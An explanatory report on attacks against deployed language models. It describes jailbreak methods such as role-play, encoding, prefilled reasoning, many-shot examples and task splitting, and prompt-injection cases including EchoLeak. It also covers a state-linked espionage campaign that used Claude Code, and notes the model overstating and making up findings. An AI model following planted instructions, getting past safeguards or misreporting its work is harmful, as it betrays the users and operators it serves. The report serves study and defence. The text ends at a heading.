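# Inference-Time Attacks on Deployed Language Models: What Testing Can Reduce and the Case for Human Oversight

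## What an attack at inference time is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, search assistants, coding tools and office software on these models, and people attack these products by writing text for the model to read. Some attackers are users who want an answer that the developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others never use the product themselves, but plant instructions in a web page, email or file for someone else's assistant to read. Security researchers call both kinds inference-time attacks because they happen during inference, when a trained model is run on an input, rather than during training.

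Developers test for these attacks before release and fix much of what they find. How the systems work strongly affects how much risk remains and whether a person should approve the most consequential output before it takes effect.

### The parts of a deployed system

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The pick is usually partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes the scores, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

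Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of a financial assistant that looks up documents before it replies. Its context might run like this:

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
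| Developer's instructions (the system prompt) | The firm that runs the assistant | The model is a financial assistant and should be concise |
| Retrieved document | Whoever published it | A company's announcement of its first-quarter results |
| User's message | The customer | A question about that company's operating cash flow |

The application joins the three parts into one sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model has no separate channel for instructions. As the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens." A sentence in the announcement that reads like an instruction therefore reaches the model the same way as the firm's own instructions.

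The first stage of training, on very large amounts of internet text, gives the model broad abilities, including some that the developer does not want people to use. Safety training then usually starts with a small, carefully made set of ideal answers. Next, the developer asks people to compare alternative answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and uses those predictions as the reward in a further round of training. This makes harmful answers unlikely, but the ability to produce them can survive, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers later try to bring it back.

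Safety training aims to make a model refuse requests that break the developer's rules, which means writing that it will not help. The refusal is only a sequence of tokens that training has made probable for such requests, and rewording a request can make it less probable. Developers also have to avoid making a model refuse too readily, because it will then turn away a nurse who asks about lethal doses as well as a poisoner.

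Many developers therefore add safety classifiers, which are separate models that read the user's input, the main model's output or both, and block what they judge harmful. A classifier typically produces a score, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking starts. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests (false positives). Classifiers can catch what the main model lets through, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target the classifier too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

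An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send emails, run code or move money. The surrounding software carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, often many times for one task. Each round can bring in more text written by strangers. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on a wrong output, for example by deleting a file, before anyone has checked it.

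### What the definition takes in and leaves out

An inference-time attack changes what a trained model reads in order to change what it does. It does not change the model's weights, and the attacker needs no access to the training data or the developer's servers. A user attacking a public chatbot needs only an account. The effect generally ends when the context does. Products that keep a memory between sessions are a partial exception, since a planted instruction may be saved to memory and reread weeks later, though the weights are still unchanged.

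Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Developers gather training text from a vast number of websites, and an attacker can tamper with some of them. Vassilev and colleagues note that the publisher of a dataset often supplies only a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A model trained on this material can behave normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input. The phrase may then act as a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to produce a whole class of forbidden output. The attacker still has to send the phrase at inference, but the weakness it exploits was created during training. Retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing also changes the weights, so it too falls outside the definition of an inference-time attack.

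Model theft is harder to distinguish from an inference-time attack, because a thief may do nothing but send queries. In model extraction, the attacker studies a model's replies to work out its architecture or weights, and researchers have recovered part of the internal structure of commercial language models this way. Theft differs in its purpose, since the thief wants a copy of all or part of the model and does not need it to misbehave. But theft can also help someone prepare an inference-time attack, because a person who holds the weights can develop attacks that an ordinary user could not.

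Models also fail with no attacker present. In a paper that Willison reviews, Google's Díaz, Kern and Olive imagine a user who tells an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike and discloses something sensitive. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li and Fung, also counts more worrying failures as risks intrinsic to the agent, including agents that deceive their users or pursue goals of their own. The harm may be the same as in an attack, but the statistics differ. A large enough sample of ordinary use gives an estimate of how often accidents happen, whereas an attacker searches for the inputs on which the system fails.

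### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The two main families of inference-time attack differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user acts against the developer by writing input that gets the model to produce what the developer forbids. In prompt injection, a third party acts against the user, or against the operator the model is working for, by placing text where the model will read and follow it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction and adds that jailbreaks are mostly used to get content that could endanger the public, while injections tend to harm particular people by leaking their private data or changing their files.

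*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an everyday example of the second family. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the user and has done nothing unusual. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and can only submit a document that the system will open.

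Li and Fung object to listing jailbreaks and prompt injection side by side because, they argue, prompt injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective it can serve. They have a point about techniques, since a planted web page can carry the same wording that a user would type to get round a refusal, and Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the methods of third-party injection. Sorting attacks by attacker and victim avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the wording. It is also more useful for choosing a defence. A company can ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but banning a recruiter would not stop a candidate who plants instructions for the recruiter's model.

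The phrase "direct prompt injection" is more confusing because authors use it for different things. Vassilev and colleagues use it for cases where the main user adds instructions to a context that already holds more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. Li and Fung apply it to any malicious text entered straight into the prompt, and their example is a user asking for prohibited content, which is a jailbreak. Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He has complained about the term's shifting meaning since at least 2024 (Willison, 2024). His definition from that period, reproduced in the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires untrusted user input to be joined to a developer's trusted prompt. By 2025 he was using "jailbreaking" for attacks in which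 someone tricks a model directly. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described only the third-party case, in which instructions are hidden in websites, emails and other sources (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

The name for an attack can depend on which definition is used. In another paper that Willison reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a car seller's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount that the seller never authorised. They call this a user prompt injection. Willison's older definition agrees, because the customer's words are combined with the seller's prompt, but his later usage would make it a jailbreak.

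Classifying the case by who attacks whom also makes it a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user, no third party has planted anything, and the rules under attack belong to the business that deployed the model. This requires a slightly broader definition of "developer" that includes the car seller, who wrote the system prompt, as well as the company that trained the model. As in the other family of attacks, however, the loss falls on one identifiable victim. Safety training is also unlikely to help the seller much, since selling a car cheaply isn't dangerous and only the seller's instructions forbid the discount.

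### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in their access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues separate three levels:

- **Full access to the weights**, or white-box access. The attacker can inspect the model's internal states and calculate how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a wanted answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this.
- **Outputs with scores.** The attacker sends inputs and receives the model's scores for the possible tokens. The scores can show that a new wording has brought the forbidden answer closer even while the reply is still a refusal. Nasr and colleagues treat this as a form of black-box access; many others call it gray-box.
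- **Outputs only.** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else, as an ordinary user of a chatbot does.

Withholding a model's weights and scores slows an attacker's search, but the levels of access are less distinct in practice than in theory. Some attacks developed on an open-weight model also work on closed ones. Li and Fung describe an attack in which Labunets and colleagues had no scores from Google's Gemini models, so they used the error figures that Google's customisation service returned to customers. They reached success rates of 65 to 82%.

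An attacker who plants a web page for a model to read may not even see the model's output, since the reply appears on the victim's screen. But the attacker can often practise on their own account with the same product.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal in a stated test. Suppose testers take 20 forbidden requests and try 10 wordings of each. If 30 of the 200 attempts get a forbidden answer, the attack success rate is 15%. Those 30 successes might fall on only 3 of the requests, or they might be spread over 12. If they are spread over 12, the attacker has obtained 60% of the forbidden answers, though the rate per attempt is still 15%. Some tests count attempts and others count requests, so readers have to check which one a reported rate uses.

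Someone must also judge whether each attack succeeded, and when there are thousands of replies, the judge is usually another model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies with experiments of its own, that the success rate depends on the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge together. When they gave the judge the same replies but a different description of the forbidden behaviour, the measured rate changed. They also found that a low rate does not always show that a model is safe, because an attack can disguise a request so heavily that the model cannot work out what to do.

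The choice of attack can matter more than any of this. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection with a benchmark's fixed list of attacks and recorded attack success rates as low as 1%. When they searched for attacks against those same defences, both rates rose above 95%.

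## Jailbreaks: how users get forbidden output

A jailbreak works when a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request in another form. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced this to two gaps that safety training leaves. The models they tested are now old, but later surveys and experiments still start from their account.

### Two gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues called the first gap competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. One of their attacks asked the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model is more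 likely to continue with the forbidden answer.

They tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It worked on seven, but on only two when they replaced the cheerful phrase with a plain greeting. Another attack banned the words that refusals usually contain and worked on eight, while a version with the rules reversed worked on none. The numbers are small, but each comparison changed only the part of the prompt that should matter if the explanation is right.

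The second gap is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits, and asked for the answers in Base64 too. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 11 of the 32 requests, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 12. Their greater ability made them more vulnerable to this attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't follow the encoding and so almost never gave a forbidden answer.

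Mixtures of techniques did best. The strongest one worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and it did about as well on 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed it. With both models, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. Claude's results also show the limits of training against one technique. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it resisted every role-play attack, including one that worked on three quarters of the requests with GPT-4, but other attacks still succeeded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the mixture is unlike anything in its safety training.

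Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not close either gap. The usual training objective rewards preferred answers but also penalises the model for moving far from its pretrained behaviour, so safety and fluency trade off at any size. Safety training also has to cover each new ability that a larger model gains.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) drew on a public attack competition in which a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Targeted work by developers made a larger difference. His team had broken every model it tried, but it needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. He credited such gains to extra classifiers and additional training.

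The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. The causes also overlap. A role-play prompt can both exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions and differ from the examples in its safety training.

### Jailbreaks as inference-time alignment

In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) criticize research for focusing on better attacks and offering little explanation of why safety training fails. In their explanation, the attacker and the developer do the same kind of work with opposite aims.

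Alignment here means shifting a model's output towards answers that score higher on some reward. Developers mostly do this in training, but they can also do it at inference by generating several candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. An attacker can do the same with a reward for harmful output, choosing among prompts instead of answers. Beetham and colleagues prove that this search approaches the best possible jailbreak as the attacker uses more computing power.

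The mathematics of safety training helps explain why forbidden answers remain for an attacker to find. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward and is never zero, though it can be tiny. Suppose the original model would have refused a request half the time and answered it half the time, and safety training favours the refusal by 999 to 1. The forbidden answer then appears once in 1,000 replies. If an attacker finds a wording that favours the answer by the same ratio, it appears in half of replies again. This example is idealised, because a real attacker can change only the prompt and can't set the ratio at will.

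The paper also introduces a "Safety-Net", a measure of how vulnerable a model is. An earlier version of the work, *LIAR* (2024), defines it by comparing two models. Someone has trained the first outright to produce unsafe output. The second starts from the safety-trained model, and the attacker then optimises it for unsafe output:

> Safety net = average unsafe reward of the first model − average unsafe reward of the second

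If the difference is small, safety training has given little protection, because an attacker who starts from the safe model does almost as well as one who never faced safety training. Beetham and colleagues prove an upper limit on this difference. Each possible answer has a value equal to its unsafe reward minus its safe reward, and the limit is the largest of these values minus the smallest. They infer that a model becomes harder to break as the two rewards move apart.

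That inference is weaker than it looks, because an upper limit can show that protection is small but not that it is large. In the simplest case they allow, the unsafe reward is the safe reward with its sign reversed, and the limit is twice the spread of the scores. Two averages of those scores can never differ by more than the spread itself, so the limit rules nothing out, and support for the claim has to come from their experiments.

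### The main kinds of jailbreak

**Role-play and false context.** A model can't check who is writing or why. Security professionals have good reason to request an attack on a system they are paid to test, but a criminal can send the same request. Users can also ask the model to play a character who has no rules, with detailed instructions that make a refusal look like a failure to play the part.

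These methods still work on some current models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A prompt that cast the model as a hostile autonomous agent succeeded 64% of the time. Writing the beginning of the model's private reasoning for it raised the rate to 92%. This second method is similar to the cheerful opening phrase but stronger, because the attacker writes the start of the model's text instead of asking for it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has been campaigning for regulation, so its figures need outside confirmation. It also found that the unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, which suggests that the refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

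**Disguised or encoded requests.** Attackers translate a request, misspell it, swap sensitive words for milder ones or encode the whole text. The main model may understand and answer a disguised request that it would refuse in plain language, while a less capable classifier may not understand the text at all. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and warned that even skilled human reviewers may struggle with disguised text without help.

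Disguising a request too heavily makes a jailbreak fail. In one test of GPT-4 with a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62% of the results were unclear, which often means the model did not understand the request. This protection shrinks as models get better at reading codes.

**Attackers can split a harmful task into parts that look harmless.** A model judges the request in its context, but the harm may come from combining several answers. Scanning a network or testing whether a password works can be part of ordinary maintenance. An attacker who keeps the overall plan elsewhere can request each step separately, and no single step gives the model much reason to refuse. The espionage campaign described below used this method on a large scale.

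Some users apply **pressure over many turns**, starting with innocent questions and moving towards the forbidden subject by asking for slightly more in each message. The model's earlier replies become part of the context and make the next step seem like a natural continuation. Kumari's *Explained*, in the Business Standard, reports that Microsoft researchers described one such technique, Crescendo, in 2024 and said it could get past safety filters in fewer than 10 exchanges. The problem persists in newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

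Language models pick up patterns from their context, so a user can show a few finished examples of a task and ask for another. An attacker can exploit this by filling the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, so that another harmful answer fits the pattern. In the 2023 tests, an attack built on a few examples worked on 53% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. Products that accept longer inputs leave room for many more examples. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, has described a related attack that uses long, code-like passages, which models wrongly treat as genuine instructions.

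In **machine-optimised** jailbreaks, a program searches for the wording. The best-known version looks for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. These strings often look like nonsense, and a filter can catch them by measuring how improbable the text is. Beetham and colleagues report that their newer method runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier methods of this type and produces natural text that is harder to detect. The highest success rate in their preprint, up to 99%, was against Vicuna-7B, a small open model much weaker than today's leading products.

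**Images and audio.** Users can also make requests with images, alone or combined with text. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that accept more than text, applies the same two causes to these models. A model may recognise the content of an image without having learned to refuse it in that form. The same reasoning extends to speech, where safety training must also cover differences in accent, speed and background noise. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, tested 39 models with text attacks and with attacks that combined text and images. All of them did worse under attack than in ordinary safety testing.

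### Combined attacks on current models

Attackers can combine these techniques, so testing each one separately can understate the risk. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, broke more than 60 publicly documented techniques into their basic parts and built software to recombine them. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models in July 2026. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these domains.

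| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expert guidance produced many more jailbreaks from half as many attempts, so the dollar figures probably overstate what a skilled attacker would spend. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that it held back some attacks and cautions that finding no universal jailbreak in the test does not certify a model as secure. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, a later AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers, supports that caution by reporting a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help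 with cyberattacks.

A model's resistance to jailbreaks can differ greatly between subjects, so a single figure for the whole model can be misleading. Davies's team took about five hours to break one model's protection against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful content from the same model. Companies had put most effort into the subjects they considered most dangerous. Someone who posts a model's offensive reply online may therefore have found a real jailbreak without coming close to the information that the strongest safeguards protect.

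### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful break-ins.

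The operators combined false context with task splitting. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the operation as defensive testing. Their software divided each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking passwords, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the whole attack, but the instances lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose.

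With this arrangement, Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It then collected passwords, moved through internal systems, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second.

People still chose the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person then spent five to 20 minutes on the review.

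The attackers had to do some of this checking for their own purposes, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though models have improved a great deal since.

Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent. It then spent 10 days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and improved its classifiers. In its account, Anthropic is describing the misuse of its own product, and it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. If they also used other models, the estimate of how much of the work people did could be too high or too low.

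### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in importance. A minor jailbreak gets output that the developer doesn't want the model to produce but that gives an attacker little help, such as a rude joke or information that any search engine returns. A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few related ones, while a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of requests.

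A jailbreak's breadth matters most when the harm takes many steps. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them isn't enough. Davies therefore reserves the term "universal" for techniques that work throughout a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters of the requests in a domain is easier to measure, but meeting it doesn't show whether the answers add up to a workable plan.

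A narrow jailbreak can be serious if what it unlocks is dangerous enough, and people can disagree about whether it is. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes the output as apparently useful for cyberattacks, while Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor, partly because less capable models could find the same software flaws.

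### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases in July 2026. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and grades them on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | No gain over existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
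| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A skilled user has to do much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret held by a trusted researcher | The technique is public, or nearly so |

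The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

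Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. Anthropic assumes that when the flaw became known in December 2021, no other tool could find it, so a jailbroken model that could would have given an attacker a new capability. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same model behaviour would score zero for capability gain and the jailbreak would fall to CJS-0.

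This makes sense as a measure of the extra harm that one jailbreak causes, but it ties the rating to other companies' safeguards. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak protection, jailbreaks of the better-protected model get a lower severity rating, even though attackers have more help overall. The rating also depends on who decides which tools count as widely available.

That choice is sensitive because Anthropic sells the models that the scale would grade, and a lower rating could help it argue against restrictions. Anthropic did invite criticism and used feedback from industry partners and the government. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses the company of trying to write rules for the whole industry. Techzine still agrees that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, though it admits that it knows few of the specifics.

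Some security practitioners want a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, whoever creates it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to fix first. CVSS is the system the security industry already uses to rate software flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released a similar framework for comment. It also has four measures, each scored from zero to three, and likewise compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum advises against relying on this first version yet. The Forum's backing makes the approach less dependent on one company, but developers are still setting the criteria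 by which others would judge their products.

0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI models, has its own severity scale. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a technique affects, which Anthropic's four axes do not, so a jailbreak that works on ten models rates as more severe than one that works on a single model.

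## Prompt injection: how outside text takes over an agent

Many security researchers call prompt injection by a third party "indirect" to distinguish it from malicious text that users type themselves. It works because language models receive instructions and other text through the same channel, and some security officials doubt that anyone will ever fully remove this weakness.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

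The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out the argument in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Its author, David C, is the Centre's technical director for platforms research. The Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and withholds most staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

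Databases take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds each command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types SQL can add commands and read or change the whole database. Attackers have exploited this for nearly 30 years.

The fix works because a database handles commands and data differently. In a parameterised query, the website sends a command with gaps where the visitor's words belong, and the database works out what the command does before it fills the gaps. It then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to store or search for.

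A language model has no such difference to build on, because it predicts the next token in the same way from the developer's instructions and a stranger's document. In David C's example of the recruiter and the doctored CV, a database would store the hidden line with the rest of the CV. A language model would use the line, like all its other input, to predict what comes next, and the line may make approval the most likely output.

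Developers try to reduce the problem by detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise their instructions over instruction-like text in the data, and marking which part of the context is data. David C argues that these methods all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that organisations should manage it as a residual risk, meaning one that remains after all safeguards are in place. If a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

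The history of SQL injection adds to his concern. Attacks peaked around 2010, long after researchers first described them, because few websites had protected themselves. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no complete fix.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. For example, a company's print service may be able to open every file. If an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll asks the service to print it, and the service checks only its own permissions, it will print the file. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the requester's permissions.

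In the CV example, the model is the deputy. It can put people on the interview list, which the candidate cannot do, and the hidden line is meant to make it use that power for the candidate. The print service's fix depends on knowing who made the request. But once the recruiter's question and the candidate's CV are in the same context, both affect the output, and nothing in the output reliably shows whether it serves the recruiter or the candidate. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

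One simple response he mentions is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use. Designs that restrict tools build on similar ideas, but they make agents less capable. The Record reports that the proposal's author admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

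### Can a model learn where instructions come from?

The Centre's argument does not rule out that a model could learn to distinguish instructions from data, even if the distinction is not built in. Models rarely confuse French with English, though nothing in their design separates the two. People also read orders and documents in the same way, but a recruiter who noticed the hidden line in the CV would not feel bound to obey it.

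Developers try to teach models the distinction through an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in the context. The developer's instructions usually rank above the user's, and text from documents, web pages and tools ranks lowest. Developers write training examples in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, such as a web page containing an instruction to ignore the user's question. Training rewards the model for answering as if that instruction were absent. Other examples reward it for following lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, because a model that ignored every user instruction would be useless.

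The hierarchy works only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. The application can put tags around outside text, and according to David C, Microsoft found that marking data this way makes injection harder. But an attacker may be able to write a fake closing tag, so the text after it appears to come from the developer.

A separate data channel prevents this forgery. The application reserves certain tokens as markers and ensures that outside text can never produce them. Designers can also add a source label to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, so that the same word is represented differently depending on whether it came from the user or a web page.

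These channels make the label reliable, but they can't guarantee that the model will respect it. Ordinary software assigns the label, and a programmer can check that code much as they would check a parameterised query. The model's response to the label depends on its weights. Training makes the model unlikely to obey labelled text similar to its training examples, but an injection in an unfamiliar form can still succeed, for the same reason that an encoded request can get past safety training.

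An attacker could send a million inputs to a parameterised database query and none would run as a command. When a defence relies on a model's learned preference about which instructions to follow, each new wording of an attack has some chance of success, so an attacker can keep trying. Nasr and colleagues searched this way against two defences that had held up well against a fixed list of attacks.

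Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. Users often want outside text to influence what an agent does, for instance when it follows installation steps in a manual or answers questions in an email. An attacker can therefore plant a false statement instead of an order. If a web page falsely claims that a piece of software needs a paid licence, an agent that never takes orders from web pages might still buy the licence because the purchase seems to serve the user's task.

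The argument is therefore strong as a claim about guarantees, but it doesn't predict how often a well-trained model will obey planted text. Developers have to measure that. David C claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from, even though Google has a commercial reason to be more optimistic.

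### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's confidential data. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from an AI system in commercial use.

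Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and files and adding what it finds to its context. An outsider who can't query a company's Copilot can still get text into that context by emailing an employee. The researchers' email looked like normal business correspondence and contained instructions for Copilot, but no malware. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve this email together with internal documents.

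Copilot could read everything the employee could read. It followed the planted instructions, picked out the most sensitive details in its context and put them into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click anything. The researchers found ways past both Microsoft's classifier for catching planted instructions and its filter on Copilot's answers.

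The case fits the description of a confused deputy because the sender had no access to the company's files, while Copilot had the employee's access to them. Copilot couldn't send emails by itself, so the attack extracted the data by a route that Copilot's designers had not intended as a tool.

In its public advisory, Microsoft describes all this in one sentence, saying that an unauthorised attacker could "disclose information over a network". GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces this description with two severity ratings, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to alter data, neither of which the database counted.

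Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence of real attacks using it. EchoLeak worked on a real product, but no company is known to have lost data through it. The fix left the underlying weakness in place. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot using messages from outside the organisation in some situations, which makes Copilot safer but may cause it to miss relevant emails.

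### What researchers found in the wild in 2026

Researchers can find planted text by searching the web, but its effects occur in other people's agents. Reports from 2026 therefore contain much better evidence of attempts than of harm.

In April, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google searched for familiar injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the matches and had people check the results. Most of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries and requests for AI agents to stay away. A small number tried to steal data, and others told agents to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered these attempts crude and the deletion text unlikely to work.

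Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the number of detections could still be small. The scan could also have missed the most capable attackers, because the archive leaves out most social media. A search for familiar phrases also won't find text written to look like normal correspondence, as the EchoLeak email was.

#### Forcepoint's ten payloads

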